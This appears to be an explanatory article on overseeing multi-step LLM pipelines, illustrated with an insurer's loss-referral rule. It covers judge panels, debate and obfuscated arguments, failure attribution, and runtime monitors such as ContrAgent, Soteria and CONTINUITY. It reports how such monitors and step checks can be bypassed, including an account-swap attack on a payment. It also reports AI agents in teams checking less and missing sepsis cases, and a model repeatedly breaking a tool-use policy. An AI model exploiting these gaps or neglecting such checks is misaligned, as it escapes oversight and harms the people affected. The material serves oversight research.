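The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges were predicted to reach 94%. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but 9.1% of them were still wrong.

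Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each question, and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. Judges may share fewer errors on clearer questions. A team also needs human labels to find out which judge is best. If it has no labels, a panel can protect it from choosing a bad judge.

### Checks that fail for different reasons

A check is most useful when its mistakes have different causes from the model's. For example, code that compares the sum of extracted losses with the total printed on the loss run is no less accurate when the prompt confuses the model. The check can still fail if the previous insurer printed the wrong total or if a bad scan obscures both figures.

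A formal specification expresses a requirement in logic so that a program can check code against it. A model can write the specification but may misstate the requirement. If a model also writes the code from the same ambiguous instruction, the code and the specification can share a misunderstanding. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

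In one example, the task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Of 30 attempts to write a specification, five were correct, but eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1, so a vote would have chosen the wrong version.

Dai and colleagues instead have the model write the specification in two formal languages:

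1. The model writes several draft specifications.
2. A program cuts the drafts into pieces and builds two small languages from them. Every draft can be expressed in both, but its structure differs between them.
3. The model writes the specification separately in each language.
4. A solver, which is a program that proves logical statements, checks whether the two versions mean exactly the same thing. The system accepts them only if they do.

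The model cannot simply copy the structure of one version into the other, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best alternative method on one set of programming tasks, and 42.9% higher on another. On the second set, accepted specifications that allowed all the correct outputs rejected 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 78.3% for the best alternative.

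The insurer could use this method for its referral rule. If one version counted losses by the date they happened and the other by the date the business reported them, the solver would find a case where they differ, and someone could clarify the rule. If both versions used the wrong date, the solver would accept them. The method also works only for rules that can be written in logic, so it could not check whether a loss is material in an underwriter's judgment.

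## Does splitting a task into steps make it easier to oversee?

When code cannot check a judgment, such as whether a loss is material, a person or another model has to review it. If a single model call read the whole application and returned only "quote" or "refer", the reviewer would have to read the whole application to check the answer. If the pipeline is split into steps, the reviewer can compare one record with one page, or one label with one loss.

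Easier oversight is a common argument for decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller steps for separate model calls. The evidence for this argument is mixed, and much depends on whether the person or model reviewing a step can see the facts that make it right or wrong.

### The case for small steps

The research organisation Ought (2020) uses the term factored cognition for dividing intellectual work into pieces small enough to check or automate one at a time. If this works, someone with little time or expertise can check part of a task even if they could not judge the whole.

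Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to training. The researcher Beth Barnes explained it in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021):

1. A model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks.
2. The person takes on a larger task, splits it up and gives the parts to this model.
3. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together.
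4. Repeating this produces a model that imitates an ever larger team.

Decomposition also allows process supervision, which judges the steps of a run, while outcome supervision judges only the result. Suppose the extraction model reports the $95,000 of water damage as $950,000. The case goes to a manager, as it should, so the outcome looks right. A reviewer who checks the steps would find the error before it causes a wrong outcome in another application. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that some tool calls, such as deleting a file, have irreversible effects, so a check on the outcome may come too late.

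Judging individual steps can also make judgments of the whole run more accurate. Fan and colleagues had models choose the best of eight attempts at each research task. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking chose correctly 56.6% of the time when it used only predicted outcomes, and 64.2% when it also rated the steps and used those ratings to choose among the attempts it expected to succeed. All five judges did better with both kinds of evidence than with predicted outcomes alone. Judging from the percentages, though, there were only 53 tasks, so DeepSeek's gain was four tasks.

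### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought tested factored cognition with people instead of models. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim using smaller claims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

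Each participant saw one step, without the rest of the argument or the review, and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true. If the participants' combined estimate for any step was too low, the method rejected the whole claim.

| What the argument contained | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
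| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Participants could reject most false claims without reading the review, but they also rejected most true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been correct about 51% of the time.

These modest results are probably too favourable, because Ought chose the thresholds for combining estimates after seeing the data. Two other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55% for the longest arguments. Participants also disagreed widely about the same step. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that splitting the argument further helped.

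### What the judge of a single step may miss

Some of the participants' mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, Ebert called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Other parts of the review made their age clear, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no short quote did so. Ought suggested letting the second expert explain such problems in their own words, but had not tested this.

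Participants also had trouble noticing missing evidence. With one choice of thresholds, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases participants had overlooked that part of the claim had no support. An insurance reviewer who sees only the extracted list has the same difficulty noticing that a theft was left out.

Other judgments don't divide well because the evidence is spread out. Two paragraphs of description in a review may show that a film is avant-garde, though no single sentence says so. Ought expected larger arguments with more steps to handle such cases better. In the insurance pipeline, a better remedy is often a larger step, though it takes longer to check. A reviewer who sees twelve small thefts one at a time may call each immaterial and miss a pattern that would be noticeable in the whole list.

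### Do separate steps show how a model reached its answer?

A model can write out its reasoning without that reasoning having determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model really reached its conclusion. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether decomposition helps with this. They gave a model related to Claude 1.3 a total of 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three methods:

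| Measure | Ordinary written reasoning | Subquestions answered in one call | Subquestions answered in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when researchers put mistakes into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a bias | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

If a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, mistakes in the reasoning should often change the answer. Writing the reasoning as subquestions, even in a single call, produced most of the improvement on this measure. A prompt can also bias the model, for example when a user suggests a wrong answer and the model follows the suggestion without mentioning it. Only separate calls reduced this effect, because the model answered each subquestion without seeing the suggestion.

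The insurer could use this when a broker's letter calls the applicant "low risk", by keeping the letter out of the materiality prompt. The protection fails if an earlier step's output includes the broker's opinion.

Separate calls also lowered accuracy compared with ordinary reasoning. Accuracy was 79.7% with examples that had no written reasoning, so separate calls kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from ordinary reasoning. The model dates from 2023, and the size of this trade-off may differ for current reasoning models. The tests are also indirect, because an answer can depend on the written reasoning and still have other causes.

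### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In some arguments a step is wrong, but nobody can tell which one. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this problem while testing debate, a method in which two sides defend different answers to a question. The debaters break their arguments into smaller claims, then focus on one claim at a time until a judge can decide it. The hope was that a judge could trust a huge argument after seeing only a small part of it, because an honest debater would show the judge any flaw.

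In experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often make an argument so long that the honest debater could not find the error, even though they knew the argument was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 95% chance of finding no error, so the argument will usually look the same as a sound one of the same length. The debaters' claims don't help the judge tell them apart, because in both cases one debater says that the argument holds and the other says that it must contain an error somewhere.

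Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also find the factors, and that is far too hard. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding the factors is much harder than running the test. Their physics examples had no such obvious difference in difficulty.

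The problem also limits iterated amplification. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong. The insurance pipeline meets the first condition because a reviewer with the documents can check all four steps. A pipeline that combined thousands of findings into one recommendation might meet neither condition.

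### A response: prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose different rules, so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. One model, the prover, gives an answer and splits the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. Another model, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
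4. The two models then debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If neither model can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the argument with 1,000 steps, the estimator can express doubt about many steps without knowing which is false. To win, the prover has to identify a wrong probability, and a dishonest prover that has hidden the flaw so well that it can't find it either cannot reliably do this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with not much more computation than the prover uses.

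The disadvantage is that some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds even if the probabilities change slightly. Suppose an argument needs all 100 of its claims to be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all are true is only 37%. An argument that needs any 60 of the 100 to be true would hardly be affected. The prover may therefore need a more robust argument for the same answer, and sometimes it cannot find one efficiently.

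An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it. The result is mathematical and does not show that models trained with these rules would play as well as the proof assumes.

### Can a judge find the step that went wrong?

If a pipeline's result is wrong, separate steps should make it easier to find out where the error began. Fan and colleagues tested this with 1,000 runs by agents that used tools. People labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and 20 models then tried to reproduce the labels. Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning did best overall. The table shows its results on the four sets of tasks:

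| Tasks | Average steps per run | Steps labelled correctly | Runs with the first error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 3.6 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| GAIA (research) | 6.5 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| BFCL (tool use) | 10.4 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14.2 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

The last column also counts runs in which both the people and the model found no error. On the longer tasks, the model was better at labelling steps but worse at finding the first error. The labelling rule may explain some of this, because people also marked steps that depended on an error as wrong until the agent corrected it. A judge that detects that a run has gone wrong can therefore label many later steps correctly without finding the first error. The tasks also differ in kind, so length may not be the only cause.

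Other researchers ask models to identify the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved a failed run. The Who&When benchmark tests this on runs in which several agents worked together. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites accuracies of only 25.5% and 8.8% from the original study, on two sets of runs. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reached 50.0% and 32.8% by tracing how information passed between steps. They identified the responsible agent more often, in 66.7% and 74.1% of runs. Their main results used GPT-4o, an older model, but three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method.

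Splitting up the judge's own work did not clearly help. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) describes a judge that can either read the whole trace at once or read one step at a time and stop at the first decisive error. In the results that Liao and colleagues collected, reading the whole trace identified the right agent in 48.3% and 59.5% of runs, compared with 34.3% and 28.3% when reading step by step. Step-by-step reading was about two percentage points better at finding the exact step. The comparison is rough because the figures may come from different experiments.

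### Is there always one faulty step?

Even experts don't always agree on which step to blame. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts labelled failed runs independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sometimes more than one step is at fault. If the extraction model misses a theft and the program fails to compare the total with the one printed on the loss run, fixing either fault would prevent the wrong quote.

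Benchmarks can also make judges look better than they are. Many contain errors that researchers inserted into otherwise normal runs, and Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that inserting an error can leave clues to its location. In the runs of one agent, picking the last step with any written reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. Small models trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to later steps. On 55 naturally occurring failures from another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn 54.5% of the time. An insurer that tests a judge on inserted errors should therefore also test it on naturally occurring ones.

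### Explaining a failure and preventing one

A more direct way to test a diagnosis is to act on it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, gave 13 models the full traces of 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, with an average of 66 steps. Each model chose one step and a replacement action. The program restored the shop to its state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue, five times in all. The score was

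success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action repeated.

The subtraction removes successes that the agent would have had anyway on a second try. In one run, the agent sent a customer an inadequate email at step 43. The agent succeeded one time in five with the original email, and every time with the rewrites from seven models. Another model changed a refund at step 42 instead, and the success rate fell from three in five to zero.

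Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by an average of 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest-scoring model raised it by 32.3. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Every model failed to repair the same five runs.

These models knew that the run had failed. Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs in progress, before the outcome was known. The supervisor could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed failed runs afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. It often stepped in early to make the agent read a document, and the agent could still make its mistake later. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks. The insurer should therefore test a live supervisor separately, even if the same model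 is good at explaining past failures.

Separate steps make this kind of experiment easy for the insurer, which can correct the extracted list from a failed run, rerun the later steps several times and see whether the referral decision changes. This only works if the trace contains every step's inputs and the rerun cannot send a real quote.

### When every agent looks after its own part

Splitting work between agents can also change how much they check. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides whether to treat hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the teams, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent.

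The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500, the average would be $1,445.

Teams generally gave less weight to catching sepsis. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, while with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A test of one agent, or of a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how another team will behave.

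Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they were less likely to find that it missed patients. When they did find this, they were also less likely to try to fix it.

The table compares several arrangements with the basic team, using results averaged over five models. The last column shows how much of each gain remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

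| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programming agents, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing the work. The document did not lead to more testing, but it probably made agents more cautious when writing their own parts. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned the safety of the whole system.

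Testing and fixing explained far less of the gap in the news task, where adjusting for them removed 16% of the single agent's advantage. The researchers also observed how much agents checked but did not control it, so they cannot prove that less checking caused the worse results. All the models were from Anthropic. A higher safety score also partly reflects a willingness to spend more on treatment.

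The agents in these teams could at least test the whole program. In a fixed pipeline, the merging model never receives the original documents, so it cannot check the extraction against them. The insurer has to assign that check to a particular person or step, with access to the documents and the power to stop a quote.

### Which steps are worth splitting?

Splitting a task into steps makes it easier to oversee when the evidence for a judgment fits inside one step. For example, a junior clerk or a small model can check extracted loss amounts one record at a time, because each check needs only the amount and the page it came from. Someone still has to read each document in full to check for missing losses. Judging whether the losses are material should stay in one step if that depends on how they relate to one another.

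Separate calls are also useful for withholding information that should not affect a judgment, as with the broker's letter, but they do harm when they withhold information needed for the judgment. A developer can test for this by giving a reviewer only what the step receives and asking whether that is enough to decide the case.

More steps also give errors more places to start and reviewers more material to search. A reviewer can manage four steps with complete records. In a chain with hundreds of steps, a reviewer who samples a few cannot rule out a single decisive error, so the insurer would need either automatic checks on every step or independent evidence about the final result. Even then, a run can break a rule when no single step is wrong.

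## How can a pipeline break a rule when every step passes its check?

A step check uses only what one step received and returned, but the insurer's referral rule covers all losses from the last five years at the moment the insurer quotes a price. It is a whole-run rule, so checking whether a run broke it requires the trace.

### A referral that never happens

Kurady and colleagues use the term compositional policy violation for a run that breaks such a rule although every step passes its own check. In one of their examples, an applicant's documents arrive one at a time. The first lists $210,000 of losses, so the referral step correctly sends the application towards an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim from the same five years. No step repeats the comparison with the $250,000 limit, so the insurer quotes automatically on losses of $285,000.

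| Step | What its check compares | Result | Total losses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the loss run | The extracted losses with the loss run | Pass | $210,000 |
| Decide on referral | The current total with the $250,000 limit | Pass | $210,000 |
| Read the later document | The new claim with the document and the five-year period | Pass | $285,000 |
| Send the quote | Nothing | No check | $285,000 |

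More accurate step checks would not help, because a check cannot distinguish two cases that give it the same input. The referral check receives a total of $210,000 whether or not another claim will arrive later, and the check on the later document receives a $75,000 claim whether the earlier losses came to $210,000 or $100,000. In each pair, only one case breaks the rule.

The referral step established that the total was at most $250,000, but that stopped being true when the new claim arrived, so Hoare's rule of composition gives no protection here.

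An obvious fix is to run the referral step last. Kurady and colleagues agree that this works for a single quantity, but object that a pipeline may check several quantities, such as losses, premium and exposure, that become final at different steps. This objection isn't strong, because a check immediately before the quote comes after all of those steps. That check is no longer a step check by their definition, because it needs totals from earlier steps. In practice, the insurer can use ordinary code to compare the latest total with the limit just before it sends a quote.

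### Four kinds of violation and their repairs

Kurady and colleagues call the $285,000 case threshold laundering and describe three other kinds of violation. Each needs a different repair.

| Type | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold laundering | A later step pushes a value over a limit after the check | Move the gate: repeat the check on the final value |
| Cumulative sum violation | Each action is within its own limit, but nothing checks their total | Add a gate for the total |
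| Authority creep | Several steps together change the figure that determines who must decide | Let the gate see the original evidence behind the figure |
| Context collapse | Successive summaries drop facts that the decision needed | Let the final review use the original documents |

Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on one purchase and $250 in a day. Three purchases of $90 each meet the first limit but break the second, which is a **cumulative sum violation**. Moving an existing check won't fix this, so the developer has to add one that keeps a running total. The program must also assign each purchase to the right customer or account. If one customer has two accounts under different names, both totals may be too low.

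In the example of **authority creep**, an insurer escalates any application with at least three material exceptions to its guidelines. The extraction step finds four. Later steps decide that two addresses are the same property, that one loss is a duplicate, and that a difference in floor area is within the permitted 5%. Only one exception remains, so nobody escalates the case. Kurady and colleagues argue that these steps jointly made a decision that none had the authority to make.

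This example is not entirely convincing. If all three steps were right, the application had only one material exception and did not need escalation. They say that removing a true duplicate corrects an error and is not authority creep, but that distinction requires a judgment call.

For a clearer case, suppose the losses total $290,000. The merging model removes a $30,000 loss as a probable duplicate, and the materiality model removes a $25,000 loss as immaterial. Both removals are debatable. Either one alone leaves the total above the $250,000 limit, but together they reduce it to $235,000. Whichever step runs second takes the total below the limit, so blaming that step would be arbitrary. The insurer could keep both the original and reduced totals, and send the case to a manager whenever the removals change the outcome.

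In an example of **context collapse**, an application contains five facts that together justify a referral. One is a $180,000 loss that is still under investigation. Three steps condense the file, and one of them keeps the amount but drops "under investigation". The underwriter receives a file with only one of the five facts and approves the application. Every check passed because each summary was faithful to the previous one. Kurady and colleagues cite a study of financial summaries in which such qualifying facts fell from 25% of the source to 9% after one compression.

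They conclude that the only real remedy is to decide again from the original documents, although this may take almost as much work as doing the task without automation. An easier but partial remedy would be to have code check that each of the five facts listed by the first step reaches the underwriter. This would not catch facts that the first step missed.

Kurady and colleagues constructed these examples, and three of the four researchers have addresses at runctrl.ai, a company in this business. They also propose a detector that recalculates totals from the original records, but report no experiment with it. Their examples show that such violations are possible, but not how often they occur. Failures of this general kind also appear in models of agent communication protocols. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ways to violate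 30 of 43 security requirements that applied across two connected systems.

### A contract over the whole trace

The contracts described so far mostly set conditions just before and after a step. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which checks contracts about a whole sequence of events. It uses assume-guarantee contracts, which have two parts:

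- The assumption states what the component's environment must do.
- The guarantee states what the component must do if the assumption holds.

A component satisfies the contract if every trace it can produce satisfies the guarantee or violates the assumption. For the insurer, the assumption could be that the document service always returns readable files, and the guarantee could be that the pipeline never sends a quote on losses above $250,000 without a manager's approval. Separating the two helps an investigator decide whether to look for a fault in the document service or the pipeline.

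ContrAgent expresses both parts in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a language for describing events in a sequence that ends. Its main operators are:

- G φ: φ is true now and at every later event.
- F φ: φ is true now or at some later event.
- X φ: φ is true at the next event.
- φ U ψ: ψ eventually becomes true, and φ is true until then.

The insurer's guarantee could be

G(quote → (total ≤ 250,000 ∨ approved)).

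The arrow means "implies" and ∨ means "or". The program updates "total" when it finds a loss, and sets "approved" to true when a manager approves the case. After each event, ContrAgent gives one of three verdicts:

- IDLE means that the assumption has failed and no later event can change that, so the contract no longer applies.
- FAIL means that the guarantee has failed in the same permanent way, while the assumption may still hold.
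- ACTIVE means neither.

In the $285,000 case, the verdicts would be:

| Event | Total | Approved? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss run adds $210,000 | $210,000 | No | ACTIVE |
| The referral step allows an automatic quote | $210,000 | No | ACTIVE |
| A later document adds $75,000 | $285,000 | No | ACTIVE |
| The pipeline proposes a quote | $285,000 | No | FAIL |

The contract is still ACTIVE after the third event because a manager could still approve the case before the quote. ContrAgent checks the proposed quote before the program sends it, so it can block the quote.

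A slightly different rule would miss the violation. The following formula says that the pipeline cannot send a quote until it has checked the losses, or that it never sends one:

(¬quote U checked) ∨ G ¬quote.

The symbol ¬ means "not". The $285,000 run satisfies this rule because the pipeline checked the losses, even though it did so too early. Xiao and colleagues use the same form to require an agent to check the policy before issuing a refund. Another of their rules forbids any change to a file after a money-laundering check. The insurer could freeze its files in the same way, but would then have to reject legitimate documents that arrive late.

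### How well did ContrAgent work?

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. The rules permitted some tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 seconds |
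| A second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |

Putting the rules in the prompt worked less well as the number of rules grew. With this method, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks that had at least ten constraints, compared with 100% with ContrAgent. With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks with ContrAgent, at 68%.

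To measure false alarms, Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts on recorded traces from 23 models. ContrAgent wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, and 4.5% for the worst. But it caught only about 75% of unsafe runs. Missing rules were the main cause, because correcting the most influential condition that ContrAgent read from the traces raised the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it caught 54.7% of 95 recorded unsafe runs, so the 98% in the live test may not hold for other tasks.

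Contracts can also reveal violations that tests of the final result miss. In recorded runs from another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policy forbade, in 97% to 99% of the runs where it achieved the right result. Because of this rule, the share of tasks it completed correctly and without a violation in all four attempts was zero. When Xiao and colleagues excluded the rule, the share rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three fields tested. The insurer should therefore report violations separately for each rule, since one minor rule can dominate the overall figure.

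Two of ContrAgent's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, which makes the software that ContrAgent grew out of.

### Checking a plan before the first action

A monitor can stop a forbidden action, but the agent still needs a permitted way to finish the task. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a monitor with a plan that software has checked in advance:

1. A model translates the written policy into logical rules about traces and writes a contract for each tool. People then correct them.
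2. For each request, the model writes a plan in a restricted programming language, with branches for different tool results.
3. Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path follows the rules. If a check fails, the model gets up to eight more attempts.
4. As the agent works, a monitor checks each proposed call against the trace and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can use the plan to find another way forward.

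For example, an airline's policy requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that the customer has not flown any part of it. If the plan omits this check, Dafny rejects it before the agent calls any tools. Other rules concern provenance, the record of where a value came from. A refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent cannot make one up.

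He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The table shows results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. The middle columns count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Best other method, no violations | Soteria, no violations | Agent without a guardrail, violations allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 56.0% | 88.0% | 64.0% |
| Retail service | 46.5% | 90.4% | 53.5% |
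| Toolathlon (files and documents) | 11.6% | 18.6% | 30.2% |

With Soteria, Opus completed more airline and retail tasks, even compared with an agent that could break the rules. On the file and document tasks, Soteria prevented violations but completed fewer tasks. Its advantage was smaller in a test that repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4 mini and allowed three planning retries. Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and the best alternative on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

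With Soteria, no model broke any of the rules in the main tests, while the other methods followed them in at most 93% of tasks. This result was partly guaranteed, because the monitor enforced the same 98 rules that He and colleagues used to count violations, so they would not have counted violations of a rule missing from the list. Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks, and they still had to correct some and add others while auditing the results.

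The monitor contributed more to compliance than the verified plans did. Without it, GPT-5.4 mini broke rules in 20% of airline tasks, even though Soteria had checked its plans. One reason is that the agent can depart from a plan. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and raised the success rate from 50% to 60%.

The monitor added negligible time, but planning was expensive in conversations because Soteria wrote a new plan at each turn. With GPT-5.4 mini, an airline task cost $0.125 with Soteria and $0.031 without a guardrail. Median planning time ranged from 0.42 to 2.67 seconds per turn across the four models. The file and document tasks needed only one plan each, and Soteria reduced their cost with Opus from $0.972 to $0.431. He and colleagues do not give a separate rate of false alarms, so wrongly blocked calls would appear only as failed or slower tasks.

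The insurance pipeline's plan is fixed in its code, so its developers could verify the plan once instead of for every application. This verification could find a path on which the pipeline adds a late claim and sends a quote without repeating the referral check.

### Keeping evidence and authority intact between steps

An approval or source record is useful to a later check only if it still applies to the value being checked. In an example from *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a security check approves a payment to "merchant 9". The next component replaces that name with an attacker's bank account and signs the result. The signature is valid, and the payment tool is on the permitted list. But the signature shows only which component wrote the account number, not whether the account belongs to the merchant.

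CONTINUITY gives each component a contract with four parts: what it needs from earlier components, what it guarantees to later ones, which fields it must preserve, and which it may change under stated conditions. Four mechanisms enforce these contracts:

- A signed grant states what the task may do. Later components may narrow this authority, but only a separate grant can widen it.
- Each protected value has a record of its source and a digest, a short code calculated from the value. If the value changes, the digest no longer matches.
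- A component that changes a protected field must supply signed evidence from a trusted source. For the payment, a directory could confirm which account belongs to merchant 9.
- Just before the action, a final gate requires a permit that works once and only for that exact action.

In the insurance pipeline, the record of a $95,000 loss could include a reference to its source page and a digest. The materiality step could label the loss but not change its amount. If the total were part of the approved action, approval for a quote based on $210,000 would not cover one based on $285,000.

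Zheng and Yang tested CONTINUITY with 2,560 simulated attacks, covering 32 kinds of fault in each of four fields, with 20 variations of each. None caused a harmful action. The strongest partial version checked the policy at one point and tied the permit to the final action, but did not verify the changes in between. It let 65.6% of the attacks through.

CONTINUITY completed all 700 legitimate tasks, with no false alarms, and sent all 200 ambiguous tasks for review. Excluding model and network calls, verification took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the whole process took 7.17 milliseconds.

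Zheng and Yang, who founded the company ZAST.AI, designed both the faults and the defence, and the test did not include a language model. The results show that the code enforces its own rules on these cases, but not how often it would stop real attacks.

CONTINUITY also cannot verify that a trusted source is right. If the extraction step is a trusted source and misreads $95,000 as $59,000, the system will protect the wrong amount. It covers only actions that pass through the final gate, so a second route for sending quotes, such as an overnight batch, would bypass every check.

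### What whole-run checks can miss

Someone has to turn the policy into rules that a program can evaluate. This is easy for a limit of $250,000 but much harder for a word such as "material". A model could interpret the word, but Kurady and colleagues point out that the whole-run check will miss a violation if that model makes the same mistake as the pipeline's model.

The trace must also contain the evidence needed for the check. If the merging step deletes a loss it has classified as a duplicate, and the pipeline does not keep the original record, nobody can later recalculate the total with that loss included. The step should mark the loss as a duplicate instead. ContrAgent similarly relies on the surrounding software to report every event correctly. Even a complete trace of a single run may not reveal some properties, such as hidden coordination between steps.

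A whole-run check has access to evidence that a step check lacks, but recalculating a total from the original documents can introduce new errors. A model may misread a date near the start of the five-year period, or count one loss twice because two documents list it under different claim numbers.

Some rules require an action after something that the pipeline cannot undo. Suppose the insurer must file a record after every automatic quote:

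G(quote → F record).

After the pipeline sends the quote, this contract stays ACTIVE because the pipeline could still file the record. It changes to FAIL only if the run ends without a record, and by then the customer has the quote. ContrAgent can remind the agent of unfinished duties when a session ends. It can also enforce a stricter rule that makes filing the record the next action, but if the filing system is down, the customer will still have a quote with no record on file. Where possible, the insurer should file the record before sending the quote.

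The same problem arises when a tool acts before a monitor examines its result. Blocking the result prevents the agent from using it but does not reverse the tool's action. If the $75,000 claim arrives after the insurer has sent the quote, the insurer needs a procedure for withdrawing or revising the quote.

### Can software predict every violation?

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide for every agent, before it runs, whether it will ever do anything dangerous. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can answer for every program.

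The proof uses an agent that first runs a harmless program p on some input x. If p stops, the agent then runs a dangerous program q. The agent is therefore unsafe on x exactly when p stops on x. An algorithm that could always predict whether such agents were safe could also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

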